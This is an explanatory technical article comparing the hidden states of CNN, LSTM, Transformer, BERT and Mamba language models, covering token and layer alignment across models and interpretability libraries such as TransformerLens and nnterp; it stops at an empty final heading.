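# Comparing the internals of BERT, Transformer, LSTM and CNN language models

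## What the four kinds of model compute and why people compare them

A neural language model converts text into numbers, transforms those numbers through a series of layers, and produces an output such as a label or a prediction of the next word. At each layer it computes vectors called hidden states, usually one for each position in the text. Research on the internals of language models studies these intermediate values. Comparative studies examine how networks with different designs, or architectures, process the same sentence between input and output.

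*Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compares four widely used models: a convolutional network (CNN), a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a Transformer, and BERT, a Transformer that Google had already trained on a large body of text. Recent comparisons usually set the Transformer against a newer design, Mamba. An example sentence from the paper, "It is very funny !", is short enough to follow through all four models.

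### Tokens and embeddings

All of these models start by splitting the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The example has five: "It", "is", "very", "funny" and the exclamation mark. A model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. A token's embedding is the same in every context, so "funny" has the same one in "a funny film" and "a funny smell". The layers above add information about the surrounding words, and the architectures differ mainly in how those layers mix information between positions.

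### The text CNN

A CNN mixes neighbouring words. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, built the simple version that Guan and colleagues later took up. Its basic part is the filter, a set of learned weights that covers a window of consecutive words. For each window the filter computes one number,

c = f(w · x + b)

where x is the word vectors of the window joined end to end, w the weights, b a constant and f a non-linear function. Kim's word vectors have 300 numbers each, so a filter of width three has 900 weights. On the example it covers "It is very", "is very funny" and "very funny !" in turn and yields three numbers. The next step, max-over-time pooling, keeps the largest of the three and drops the others, and with them the record of where in the sentence the best match lay.

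Kim used 100 filters for each of the widths three, four and five, so a sentence of any length becomes 300 numbers, which a final layer converts into probabilities for the labels. Filters of different widths all take the embeddings as input and run in parallel. Guan and colleagues used widths one, three, five and seven. The four CNN "layers" in their results are these parallel groups of filters, so none is deeper than another. A filter only combines words that fit in its window, so a width-three filter never combines "It" with "funny". Stacking convolutional layers would let the network combine words that are farther apart, but Kim's network has only one.

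### The LSTM

An LSTM takes the words in order and carries a memory from each to the next. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, designed it so that error signals, from which a network learns, could travel back across many steps without fading. The memory is a vector, the cell state c, and gates control what enters and leaves it. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes it from the current word and the previous hidden state, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. In the usual form, the update at word t is

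cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate i how much of the new content g enters, and the output gate o how much of the memory shows in the hidden state h. The 1997 design had no forget gate. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added it because the state could otherwise grow indefinitely on long unbroken input.

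In the example, the contribution of "It" to the memory passes through four more forget gates before the sentence ends. About 66% of the contribution remains if the gate is 0.9 each time, and about 6% if it is 0.5. The hidden state at "very" contains nothing about "funny", which comes later. Many LSTM classifiers address this by adding a second pass from right to left and joining the two vectors at each word. They also stack layers, with the hidden states of one layer as inputs to the next. Either c or h could be called the hidden state, but comparisons normally use h, which the next layer receives.

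### The Transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped both recurrence and convolution. Their layer connects every token to every other directly, through attention. To update the vector at "funny", the layer multiplies that vector by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vectors of all five tokens by two further matrices to get a key and a value for each. The dot product of the query with a key gives a raw score for that token, and the softmax function turns the five scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under these weights. For all positions at once,

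Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key, and the division keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. A layer runs several such computations, or heads, in parallel; the original had eight. Each head produces 25 attention weights for the example, five for every token.

A feed-forward part then processes each position separately. In the original Transformer, it expands the 512 numbers at a position to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the result to 512 numbers again. Researchers usually call the 2,048 intermediate values the Transformer's neurons. Neither part depends on word order, so the model adds a position code to each embedding at the start.

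"It" and the exclamation mark are one step apart in an attention layer and four steps apart in an LSTM. Vaswani and colleagues argued that shorter paths make long-range dependencies easier to learn. But the amount of computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length.

Both parts of the layer add their output to the vector they received. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position, which is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, the residual stream. In modern models this is the hidden state that most comparisons use. BERT and the original Transformer rescale the vector after every addition, so the plain sum only approximates their hidden state. The stream has no privileged basis, which means that rotating it along with all the matrices that act on it would not change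 the model's behavior. The 40th number in one model's hidden state therefore does not naturally correspond to the 40th number in another's, even when the two models share an architecture.

### BERT

BERT adds very little to this design. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, call their implementation "almost identical to the original", and they use only the half of the translation model that encodes the input. The smaller version has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. Pre-training on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia sets BERT apart. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a mask, and trains the network to recover the originals. If the mask falls on "funny", the network has to predict it from "It is very" on the left and the exclamation mark on the right. The network also learns to judge whether one passage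 really followed another. To fine-tune BERT for a particular task, developers then add an output layer and continue training all the parameters on labelled examples. For classification, the output layer takes the hidden state of a special marker in front of every input, a position that Kim's CNN does not have.

The plain "Transformer" in the 2019 comparison is a scratch Transformer, which learns only from the task at hand. Comparing it with BERT mainly tests the effect of training, while comparing it with an LSTM on the same data tests the effect of architecture. BERT and an LSTM differ in both training and architecture, so comparing them cannot by itself show which is responsible for a difference. BERT and the scratch Transformer also differed in depth in 2019, since BERT had 12 layers and the other stacked models had five or six.

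The direction of attention also matters. OpenAI's first GPT is the same size as the smaller BERT and has nearly the same architecture, but each of its tokens can attend only to tokens on its left. The hidden state at "very" therefore can't depend on "funny" in GPT or a one-way LSTM, whereas in BERT it can depend on the whole sentence.

### Mamba

Mamba is a return to recurrence. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, start from the point that attention does not compress the context at all, since it keeps every earlier token available, whereas a recurrent model has to fit the context into a state of fixed size. Earlier state-space models updated that state by the same rule at every word. Mamba computes the rule from the current token, so some words can persist in the state while others fade. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update in Mamba's second version as

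hₜ = αₜ hₜ₋₁ + γₜ Bₜ xₜ

where x is the input, α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast old content decays, and γ and B determine how strongly and where new content enters. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, liken the decay and entry terms to the forget and input gates of an LSTM. The likeness is loose: an LSTM's gates also depend on its previous hidden state, and Mamba's terms depend on the input alone.

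A Mamba block also contains a short convolution over neighbouring tokens, and it adds its output to a residual stream as a Transformer layer does. "Hidden state" can therefore mean either the residual stream, which changes from layer to layer, or the recurrent state h inside a block, which changes from token to token. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compares residual streams and leaves h aside. Like that paper, most comparisons from 2025 and 2026 pair a Mamba with a Transformer. Lahoti and colleagues note that Transformers remain the industry standard, but the pairing matters in practice because several large hybrid models now combine attention with Mamba-2-type layers.

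### Why people compare them

Developers compare models because they have to choose one for a task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification*, present DeepNLPVis, a visual tool for inspecting different text classifiers in the same terms. Before building it, they sent a questionnaire about what likely users needed to students in three research groups at one university and to developers at a technology company. Of the 46 questionnaires returned, 38 were complete enough to use. On average, respondents had tried five models in their latest project. Asked about a tool for investigating and comparing models in a unified way, 84.2% rated their interest 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Understanding how a model's behaviour evolves from layer to layer was important or very important to 63.2%. They were less interested in parts specific to one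 architecture, such as recurrent cells. Most respondents (89.5%) looked at the training loss, but only 34.2% already used software made for understanding models.

The first two of those percentages are 32 and 24 people, and the question about interest described the kind of tool that Li and colleagues were about to build. The survey is decent evidence of a need in that circle but weak evidence about anyone else. It also concerns people who trained their own classifiers in 2022. Li and colleagues were also thinking of small devices, since a CNN or an LSTM that comes close to BERT on some task could run on a phone.

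More recent work has a scientific motive. Interpretability research, which tries to reverse-engineer networks, has mostly dealt with Transformers, and Wang and colleagues ask whether its findings will hold for other architectures. The answer affects how much of the present understanding will remain useful. A practical benefit is harder to demonstrate. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) related four Transformers and a Mamba through their hidden states and used the result to pick a model for each question. On four types of task, this never did better than using the strongest model for every question.

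### What there is to compare

"Internals" covers several kinds of quantity, and the architectures do not all have the same ones.

| Model | How tokens affect one another | What a "layer" is | Usual hidden state | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text CNN | Within a filter's window | All filters of one width, parallel to the rest | Filter outputs, before or after pooling | None |
| LSTM | Through a state that passes from word to word | One recurrent pass over the text | h at each word; the cell state c is separate | None in the basic design |
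| Transformer, BERT | Through weighted averages over tokens | Attention plus a feed-forward part | Residual stream at each token | One set per head |
| Mamba | Through a fixed-size state and a short convolution | One block with convolution, recurrence and gate | Residual stream at each token; the recurrent state is separate | None computed directly |

Neurons are hard to match across architectures. Wang and colleagues found hardly any counterpart in Mamba to the feed-forward neurons of a Transformer, so they used features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of hidden states. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns these directions by rewriting each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Wang and colleagues gave each of their two models a dictionary of 24,576 features for hidden states of 768 numbers. The method needs only hidden states, so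 it suits both Mamba and Transformers.

Even when two models have the same kind of quantity, their numbers are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Guan and colleagues call this requirement coherency, where a score has the same meaning across positions, layers and models. In their example, a gradient-based score singled out the third layer of a network only because that layer's parameters were large. Feature counts can mislead too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) withdraws an earlier count for a Mamba and a Transformer because the two sparse autoencoders had different dimensions. The same layer number can also refer to different relative depths. The five models of Gabriel and colleagues have between 17 and 49 layers, so layer 12 lies about 70% of the way through the shallowest Transformer and a quarter of the way through the Mamba.

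## Matching words, positions and layers across models

Researchers usually compare hidden states for one word in one sentence, at a stated layer. If a model has several vectors for that word, they also state the rule for combining them.

### One word in several pieces

Every model has a tokeniser, a program that splits text into tokens, and different tokenisers can split the same text differently. In the sentence "Great anticipation followed", model A might keep "anticipation" whole while model B splits it into "ant", "ic", "ipa" and "tion", an example from *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026). If the other two words stay whole, model A has three tokens and model B has six. Position 3 is then "followed" in A and "ic" in B, so a program that pairs vectors by position compares unrelated text. To match the word "anticipation" across the models, the program must compare one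 vector from A with some summary of four vectors from B.

Common ways to summarize a word's piece vectors are to take the first, the last or the mean. If the first entries of B's four vectors are 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9, the first entry of the summary is 0.2, 0.9 or 0.4, respectively. In a model that reads from left to right, the first piece is a poor choice because its vector cannot depend on the pieces that follow. For example, "ant" has the same hidden state in every word that starts with that piece, as long as the preceding text is the same.

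The first piece also does badly in practice, even in models that read in both directions. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, tested nine pooling rules on two multilingual Transformers, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. The two tokenisers treated only 58 of 2,800 test words alike, and 51 of those were words that neither split. At layer 6 of mBERT, a small classifier identified the case of Finnish nouns with 33.0% accuracy from the first piece and 90.7% from the last, as expected in a language that marks case at the end of the word. Arabic case was the only grammatical task where the first piece did better, by about three points. The gap between the first and last pieces was widest in the lower layers. The choice of piece matters less in English, where mBERT splits 14.3% of words, than in Finnish, where it splits 67.3%.

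A learned weighted average worked best for these grammatical tasks, and it put its largest weight on the last piece more than 80% of the time. But learning the weights makes models harder to compare, because some of the difference between two models may come from their pooling weights. Always using the last piece is a reasonable fixed alternative.

Later work explains why it works. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), Kaplan and colleagues found that layers 1 and 2 of Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta, give extra attention to the earlier pieces of a split word, and that this attention then drops. Busigin and Pinter tested how twelve Transformers combine the pieces by artificially splitting words that a tokeniser would keep whole and checking whether the hidden state at the last piece came to resemble the one for the intact word. The models combined the pieces at the last piece, mostly within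 the first 6% to 30% of the layers. In Llama 2-7B, which has 32 layers, two-piece words were largely complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6. Models that learn a separate code for each absolute position needed five to ten layers, while models with rotary encoding, which gives attention access to the distance between tokens, needed one to five.

Early layers are therefore risky to compare across tokenisers. At layer 2, model B's state at "tion" may still represent a fragment while model A already has the whole word, and the difference would come from the tokenisers alone. Assembly can also fail altogether. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama predicted nearly the same next words as for the intact word, but when they split it into "advance" and "d", Llama continued as if "d" began a new word. Their method needs an intact version to compare against,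 so it leaves out the rare words and names that tokenisers always split.

A bidirectional LSTM needs a different version of the last-piece rule, because its backward pass finishes a word at the first piece. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) concatenates the forward state at the last piece with the backward state at the first. As an alternative, it averages each direction's states over the pieces and concatenates the two averages.

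Researchers can avoid having to match tokens across models by choosing models with the same tokeniser, though few pairs share one. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz did this with Pythia and Mamba, and again with Falcon and FalconMamba.

### Attention weights and importance scores

Attention weights need a separate rule because each weight links two tokens. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) gives the standard one, which sums the weights that go to the pieces of a word and averages the weights that come from them. Suppose that in model B "followed" puts weights of 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20 on the four pieces of "anticipation", 0.25 on "Great" and 0.35 on itself. Summing gives "anticipation" a weight of 0.40, and the three word-level weights add up to 1. Averaging would give it 0.10 and leave a total of 0.70. The weights that come from each piece already add up to 1, so averaging the four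 sets keeps that total.

Attribution scores, which say how much an input word matters, also add up. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing large models through such scores, divides each token's score evenly among its characters and then sums the characters of each word:

word score = Σ (token score / token length), over the characters of the word

If a token's score is split evenly among its characters, a score of 0.3 for "ant" gives each letter 0.1. Many tokenisers attach the space before a word to its first token. If the recorded span of "ant" includes that space, it has four characters, each gets 0.075, and the space's share belongs to no word.

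### Aligning two token sequences

Spaces also make it harder for a program to work out which tokens belong to which word. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) concludes that character positions alone are not enough, because of these attached spaces and because some tokenisers merge characters differently depending on context. Its routine treats every stretch of text without a space as a word. It then tokenises the text from the end of one word to the end of the next and labels the resulting tokens with that next word's number. Under this definition, a space before punctuation can change the word count, so "It is very funny !" has five words and "It is very funny!" has four.

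Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, do without words. They needed 100 million pairs of hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, to train a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for both models. Their appendix gives a procedure called window expansion, which goes through both token sequences at once:

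1. Skip tokens that contain only whitespace or a special marker.
2. Turn the current token of each model back into text. If the texts match, keep both hidden states and move on.
3. If they differ, add the next token to the window with the shorter text and compare again.
4. When the windows match, keep the hidden state at the last token of each and start new windows.
5. If no expansion produces a match, stop and return the pairs found so far.

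In the paper's example, one model has the token "1989" and the other has "198" and "9". The procedure compares "1989" with "198", finds no match, and expands the second window to include "9". The two strings now match, so it pairs the state at "1989" with the state at "9". For "anticipation", the procedure would need three expansions to pair the state at the whole word with the state at "tion".

The procedure aligned 992 of 1,000 test texts for Llama and Qwen, and 991 for GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model. Seven of the eight Llama and Qwen failures were chat transcripts, and most involved unusual characters such as curly quotation marks, arrows or box-drawing symbols. The text can therefore nearly always be matched, but this does not establish that the paired states represent the same content. Jiralerspong and Bricken only hope that the last token captures its whole window. Work by Busigin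 and Pinter supports that hope for most words beyond the early layers.

A window need not be a whole word. If one model had "ant" and "icipation" and the other had the four pieces, the procedure would first pair "ant" with "ant" and then pair "icipation" with the remaining three pieces. A study of words should keep only the windows that close at the end of a word. *SharedSAE* (2026) extends the procedure to any number of models and runs it on four. It ignores differences in capitals and spacing and limits each window to 16 tokens. Each added model makes matches rarer, because a window can close only where all the tokenisers have a boundary.

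Some vectors are unusable even when they are correctly aligned. Qwen produced hidden states up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token of a text. Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded from training any vector more than twice the median length in its batch.

### States that only some models have

Attention weights can be compared only between models with attention layers. The entry for a basic LSTM or CNN should be "absent", because a zero would mean that the model had attention weights and assigned the word no weight.

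A text CNN has no vector for a single word, because each filter output belongs to a window and a word can lie in several windows. When hidden states and words do not correspond one to one, Li and colleagues' DeepNLPVis forms a word's vector by concatenating all the hidden states that the word affects. For example, Kim's 100 filters of width three cover "It is very funny !" in three windows. "It" lies in one window and gets a vector of 100 numbers, "funny" lies in two and gets 200, and "very" lies in all three and gets 300.

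DeepNLPVis can use vectors of different lengths because it reduces each one to a single number, the amount of information that the vector passes on to the prediction. Measures such as cosine similarity need vectors of equal length. The vectors of neighbouring words also overlap, since the outputs for "is very funny" are part of the vectors for "is", "very" and "funny".

After max-over-time pooling, any word can affect any pooled number, so the concatenation rule gives every word the same vector, and the pooled layer can only represent the sentence as a whole. Guan and colleagues avoid this problem by joining a layer's hidden states at all positions into one long vector and estimating how much information it contains about each input word. This method also makes sense for a pooled layer. To study what the models use for prediction, they take the vector the output layer receives, such as the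 state at BERT's opening marker.

For an LSTM or Mamba model, researchers also have to choose between a layer's output and the memory it carries from one token to the next. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz use the output, the residual stream, because Mamba and Transformers both update it by addition at every layer, so the same framework applies to both.

That choice is right for studying how a model represents the current word, but not for studying what it retains from earlier words, because the recurrent state holds that information. The closest equivalent in a Transformer is the store of keys and values for all the earlier tokens. This store has no fixed size, so it cannot be compared with the recurrent state entry by entry.

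### Which layers to compare

When models differ in depth, researchers often match layers by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 6 of the 12-layer BERT is then matched with layer 12 of the 24-layer BERT. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compared these two BERTs and found that layers at the same relative depth were more alike than layers at different ones. XLNet, a Transformer that learns to predict words in shuffled order, did not fit this pattern. Its lower layers resembled BERT's higher layers, and Wu and colleagues suspect that its training objective is the reason.

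Recent work supports matching layers by relative depth as a default. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) fitted linear maps between models with different numbers of layers and found the best fits between layers at the same relative depth. Work on matched features also supports this default, as do the similarity scores that Wolfram and Schein (2025) computed for 24 models in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*.

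Matching layers by relative depth is only approximate. In Wolfram and Schein's own opening example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten other texts most similar to a given news text. The models have 32 and 42 layers, so these layers are 31% and 48% of the way through. Matching strictly by relative depth would have paired Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) uses a program to learn the correspondence. The program matched each layer of one model to a weighted mix of several layers of the other. Most of the weight was on layers at similar relative depths, but when the models differed in depth, the match departed from equal relative depth in the middle of the network.

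A third option is to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and take the best matches. This finds displaced pairs such as the XLNet one, but it inflates the scores. A 12-layer BERT and a 24-layer BERT have 288 possible pairs, and the highest of the 24 scores for each layer of the smaller model will be high partly by chance. Choosing the pairs on one set of texts and scoring them on another removes this inflation. Publishing the full grid of scores lets readers see how clear the match was.

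Relative depth also depends on what counts as a layer. A Transformer layer adds to the residual stream twice and a Mamba block only once, so Ben-Artzy and Schwartz place the halfway point at layer 12 of Pythia and layer 24 of Mamba. Some authors call the embeddings layer 0, while Busigin and Pinter count the first Transformer block as layer 0. Embeddings are a poor test of agreement between models. Gabriel and colleagues measured agreement of 0.90 and 0.93 between their models' embeddings, which they attribute to the words that the test texts share.

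The 2019 comparison by Guan and colleagues also seems to count layers differently across models. They describe a Transformer with three attention layers and an LSTM with four recurrent layers, each followed by a pooling layer and a fully connected layer. Their layer-by-layer results show five layers for the Transformer and six for the LSTM, so the counts probably include the pooling and fully connected layers. All twelve of BERT's layers are Transformer layers, but the last two of the five layers (40%) in the Transformer trained from scratch would contain no attention.

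Li and colleagues compared a 12-layer BERT with a 4-layer LSTM that took its input from ELMo, an earlier pre-trained recurrent model. By relative depth, the LSTM's first layer corresponds to BERT's layer 3. If ELMo's layers are also counted, and it has its usual two recurrent layers, the LSTM's first layer is the third of six and corresponds to BERT's layer 6.

Relative depth has no meaning for a CNN with parallel filters, so the label should give the filter's width and leave the depth blank. A best-match comparison can still include such a CNN, as can a comparison that uses only the vector passed to the output layer.

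### Vectors of different widths

Guan and colleagues describe a Transformer trained from scratch with 256 numbers in each hidden state, while the smaller BERT has 768. Keeping only the first 256 entries of BERT's vector would not make the two comparable, because entries at the same position in the two models' vectors do not correspond to each other.

One way to compare models of different widths is to compare relations within each model. If "funny" is closer to "amusing" than to "table" in both models, they agree on that point. Wolfram and Schein's nearest-neighbour score works this way. Another way is to fit a linear map from one model's space to the other's, which needs plenty of data. A map from 768 numbers can usually reproduce any targets exactly for up to 768 words, so a good fit is evidence of similarity only on words not used to fit the map.

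Width also affects the Euclidean length of vectors. If the entries have the same typical size, a vector of 768 numbers is about 1.7 times as long as one of 256. Jiralerspong and Bricken, whose second pair of models has widths of 4,096 and 2,880, rescale both sets of hidden states to the same median length so that neither dominates training. A probe that reads 768 numbers also has three times as many weights to fit as one that reads 256.

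### A shared output record

Researchers have to store these choices with the vectors, or nobody can tell later what a difference between them means. Software with a common interface can supply the layer number and the width, but the researcher has to choose the pooling rule and the kind of state. The table gives an example record for the word "funny" in "It is very funny !". The sizes for the LSTM and the Transformer trained from scratch come from Guan and colleagues, and the CNN uses Kim's 100 filters of width three. A three-layer Transformer has no layer at exactly half depth, so the table uses layer 2.

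| Field | BERT | Scratch Transformer | LSTM | CNN | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters of the word, counted from 0 | 11–15 | 11–15 | 11–15 | 11–15 | Matching the word after a change of tokeniser |
| Tokens or windows used | Token 5, after the marker | Token 4 | Token 4 | Windows 2 and 3 | Word-level comparison: vectors of different words may form a pair |
| Pooling rule | Last piece | Last piece | Forward state at last piece, backward state at first | Join all windows with the word | Comparison of grammar, above all in low layers |
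| Kind of state | Layer output | Layer output | h, both directions | Filter outputs before pooling | Comparison of representations: memory may pass for output |
| Layer and total | 6 of 12 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 | Width three, no depth | Any claim about early or late layers |
| Width | 768 | 256 | 1,536 | 200 | Comparison of vector lengths and probe scores |
| Words that can affect the state | All five | All five | All five | All except "It" | Comparison of how models use context |
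| Attention weights | 12 heads | 4 heads | Absent | Absent | Comparison of attention: a gap may pass for a zero |
| Vector the output layer reads | Marker's state at layer 12 | State at the first position | Maximum over positions | Maximum over windows | Comparison of what the models use to predict |
| Training | Pre-trained, then fine-tuned | Task data only | Task data only | Task data only | Tracing a difference to architecture |

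## Software that gives different models the same interface

To fill in such a record, a program has to fetch the hidden states from each model's code, which differs from model to model. Most researchers load their models from HuggingFace's transformers library, where each architecture has its own naming conventions. For example, *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) notes that the stack of layers is at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in LLaMA, so a program written for one stops with an error on the other. The researcher notices such an error immediately and loses a few minutes.

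### Silent format errors

Differences in format are more dangerous because the program may keep running. A layer can return its hidden states as a tensor (an array of numbers) or as a tuple (a short list) whose first item is that tensor. In version 4.54 of the transformers library, Llama and Qwen layers began returning tensors instead of tuples. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

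When a program runs eight sentences of ten tokens each through a model with 768 numbers per hidden state, a layer's hidden states form an 8 × 10 × 768 array. Programs written for layers that return a tuple use `output[0]` to get this array. If the layer returns the array itself, the same expression selects only the first sentence, and Python raises no error. An average over all tokens then covers 10 tokens instead of 80. If the program sets `output[0]` to zero to test how much the layer matters, it changes only one of the eight sentences, and the average effect comes out about eight times too small.

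Tensor and tuple outputs are both still in use. A GPT-2 layer returns a tensor while the attention module inside it returns a tuple, according to the November 2026 documentation of NNsight, a library for reading and changing a model's internals. A third-party guide, skills.sh's *nnsight-remote-interpretability*, still includes `[0]`, which selects the first item of a tuple, after a GPT-2 layer's output.

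LSTMs and CNNs also order the axes of their arrays differently. In PyTorch, the framework behind most of these models, convolution layers put the filters before the positions. For "It is very funny !", Kim's 100 filters of width three produce a 1 × 100 × 3 array, which a program written for Transformers would treat as 100 tokens with three numbers each. PyTorch's LSTM layers put positions before sentences by default, so the same program would treat one sentence of five tokens as five sentences of one token.

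### Three designs

TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created for reverse-engineering GPT-style models, originally had its own implementation of the Transformer and converted every supported model to it, so the same analysis code worked on all of them. But each new architecture needed a new implementation inside the library, and any deviation from HuggingFace's version could cause bugs. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) calls adding models the biggest difficulty with the old design. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families, and requests for others accumulated. The conversion also takes extra memory. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) benchmarked several libraries and found that this overhead scaled poorly with model size.

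NNsight leaves the model's code as it is and relies on hooks. A hook is a function that PyTorch runs whenever a chosen part of the model finishes its computation. It receives that part's output and can save or replace it. A researcher writes ordinary Python that refers to a layer's output as if it already existed, and NNsight carries out the instructions while the model runs. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *NNsight and NDIF*, paired the library with a remote service, so the same code can also run on models too large for the researcher's own machine. NNsight works with any PyTorch model and gives exactly the numbers that the original code computes. The drawback is that every model keeps its own names and formats.

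An adapter also keeps the original code, but adds a translation layer. Dumas's library nnterp is a thin wrapper around NNsight that renames GPT-2's `transformer.h` and LLaMA's `model.layers` to `layers`. For either model, `layers_output[5]` then gives the hidden states of layer 5 as a tensor, whatever the layer returns. TransformerLens took the same approach in April 2026 with a new loading system, TransformerBridge, which keeps HuggingFace's implementation and uses one adapter per architecture to map each model's parts to a small set of standard components.

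Adapters depend on code that other people maintain. To read attention weights, nnterp looks up intermediate variables inside HuggingFace's code, so a renamed variable can break the lookup. It also needs a slower implementation of attention, because fast ones such as Flash Attention do not expose the weights. An adapter often has to do more than rename a model's parts. The model CodeGen stores its query, key and value matrices in one block in the order query, value, key, as TransformerLens' *supported_architectures package* documents. An adapter written for the usual order would swap the keys and values without causing a shape error, because both have the same shape.

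The TransformerLens code repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, includes a fix for one such bug, in which the attention code read a position-encoding setting but never applied it. On some models the result differed from HuggingFace's by about 0.005.

### What automatic checks catch

When nnterp loads a model, it runs four tests. The first checks that the outputs of the model's parts have the expected shapes. This test caught the 4.54 change on the first day. But the hidden states before and after a layer have the same shape, so a program that fetches the wrong hidden states still passes. The second test checks that attention weights sum to 1, but weights from the wrong layer, or from the right layer with its heads in the wrong order, also sum to 1.

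The third test changes internal values and checks that the model's output changes. Almost any change inside a network affects the output, so the test can pass even when the change is at the wrong layer. Finally, nnterp skips layers and checks that causality still holds, meaning that no token depends on later ones. A left-to-right model has this property whichever layers nnterp skips, so the test cannot confirm that they were the intended ones.

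Dumas describes nnterp's tests as sanity checks that may miss subtle bugs, and according to the nnterp documentation, an untested architecture that loads is only probably working correctly. TransformerLens has a stricter suite that compares each adapter's outputs with those of the HuggingFace model. An internal value can still be mislabeled when the outputs match, and the component tests don't reproduce the model exactly. The Gemma 3 tests use one kind of position encoding throughout, although layers 5, 11, 17 and 23 of the model use another.

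Researchers can also run their own test, which takes little compute. They feed the recorded hidden states of one layer into the next layer and compare the output with the recording for that next layer. A mismatch means that at least one of the two recordings is mislabeled.

### Weight processing

Two tools can also record different numbers for the same model even when both work correctly. For example, the older TransformerLens changed a model's weights when loading it, which simplified analysis without changing the model's predictions.

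One of these changes is folding. Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry of the result, x̂, by a learned number in γ and adds one from β. The next step multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds b. Folding moves γ and β into that step:

W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = W′x̂ + b′, where W′ = W diag(γ) and b′ = Wβ + b

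For example, let x̂ be (1, −1), γ be (2, 0.5) and W be (3, 4), and let β and b be zero. Without folding, the normalised vector is (2, −0.5) and the output is 3 × 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 4. With folding, the vector is (1, −1), the weights are (6, 2) and the output is again 4. A tool that records the normalised vector gets different numbers in the two cases.

The library can centre the residual stream by subtracting the mean from everything the layers write into it. This doesn't change the model's predictions, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway, but it can change how similar two hidden states are. For example, centring turns (4, 2, 0) into (2, 0, −2) and (2, 4, 0) into (0, 2, −2), which lowers their cosine similarity from 0.8 to 0.5. A researcher who compared raw states from one model with centred states from another could mistake the effect of centring for a difference between the models.

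TransformerLens also centred the scores for the possible next tokens. Scores of 3 and 1 become 1 and −1, and softmax gives probabilities of 88% and 12% either way.

TransformerLens version 3 keeps HuggingFace's weights unless the user asks for the old processing. The migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour. Under default settings, GPT-2 therefore gives different hidden states in versions 2 and 3, and a probe or sparse autoencoder fitted to the old states will receive shifted inputs from the new version. Raw weights are better for comparing architectures, because the centring in the old processing is harmless only if the model's normalisation subtracts the mean, and Llama's RMSNorm does not. The record should give the library's version and any processing next to the kind of state.

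### A common name and a common meaning

Even with a uniform naming scheme, it can be unclear which quantity a name refers to. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` twice, once for the residual stream after attention and once for the output of attention alone. If an entry of the stream is 5.0 before attention and attention adds 0.3, the recorded value would be 5.3 under the first definition and 0.3 under the second. Both arrays have the same shape, so a shape check would not show which one the library returned. Subtracting the stream before attention from the recorded array and comparing the result with attention's output would.

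Sometimes the quantity being compared doesn't exist in one of the models. In GPT-2, the feed-forward part receives the residual stream after attention has added to it. In Cohere's models, attention and the feed-forward part receive the same normalised state and the model adds their outputs, so there is no state after attention to compare. The standard name `ln1` refers to the normalisation before attention, but in the first GPT the corresponding normalisation comes after attention.

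Embeddings can differ in scale too. Two translation models, Marian and M2M100, multiply their embeddings by the square root of the hidden state's width. TransformerLens records them before the multiplication in Marian and after it in M2M100. At a width of 1,024, the factor is 32, which would hide any real difference in vector length.

### Tools for BERT, LSTMs, CNNs and Mamba

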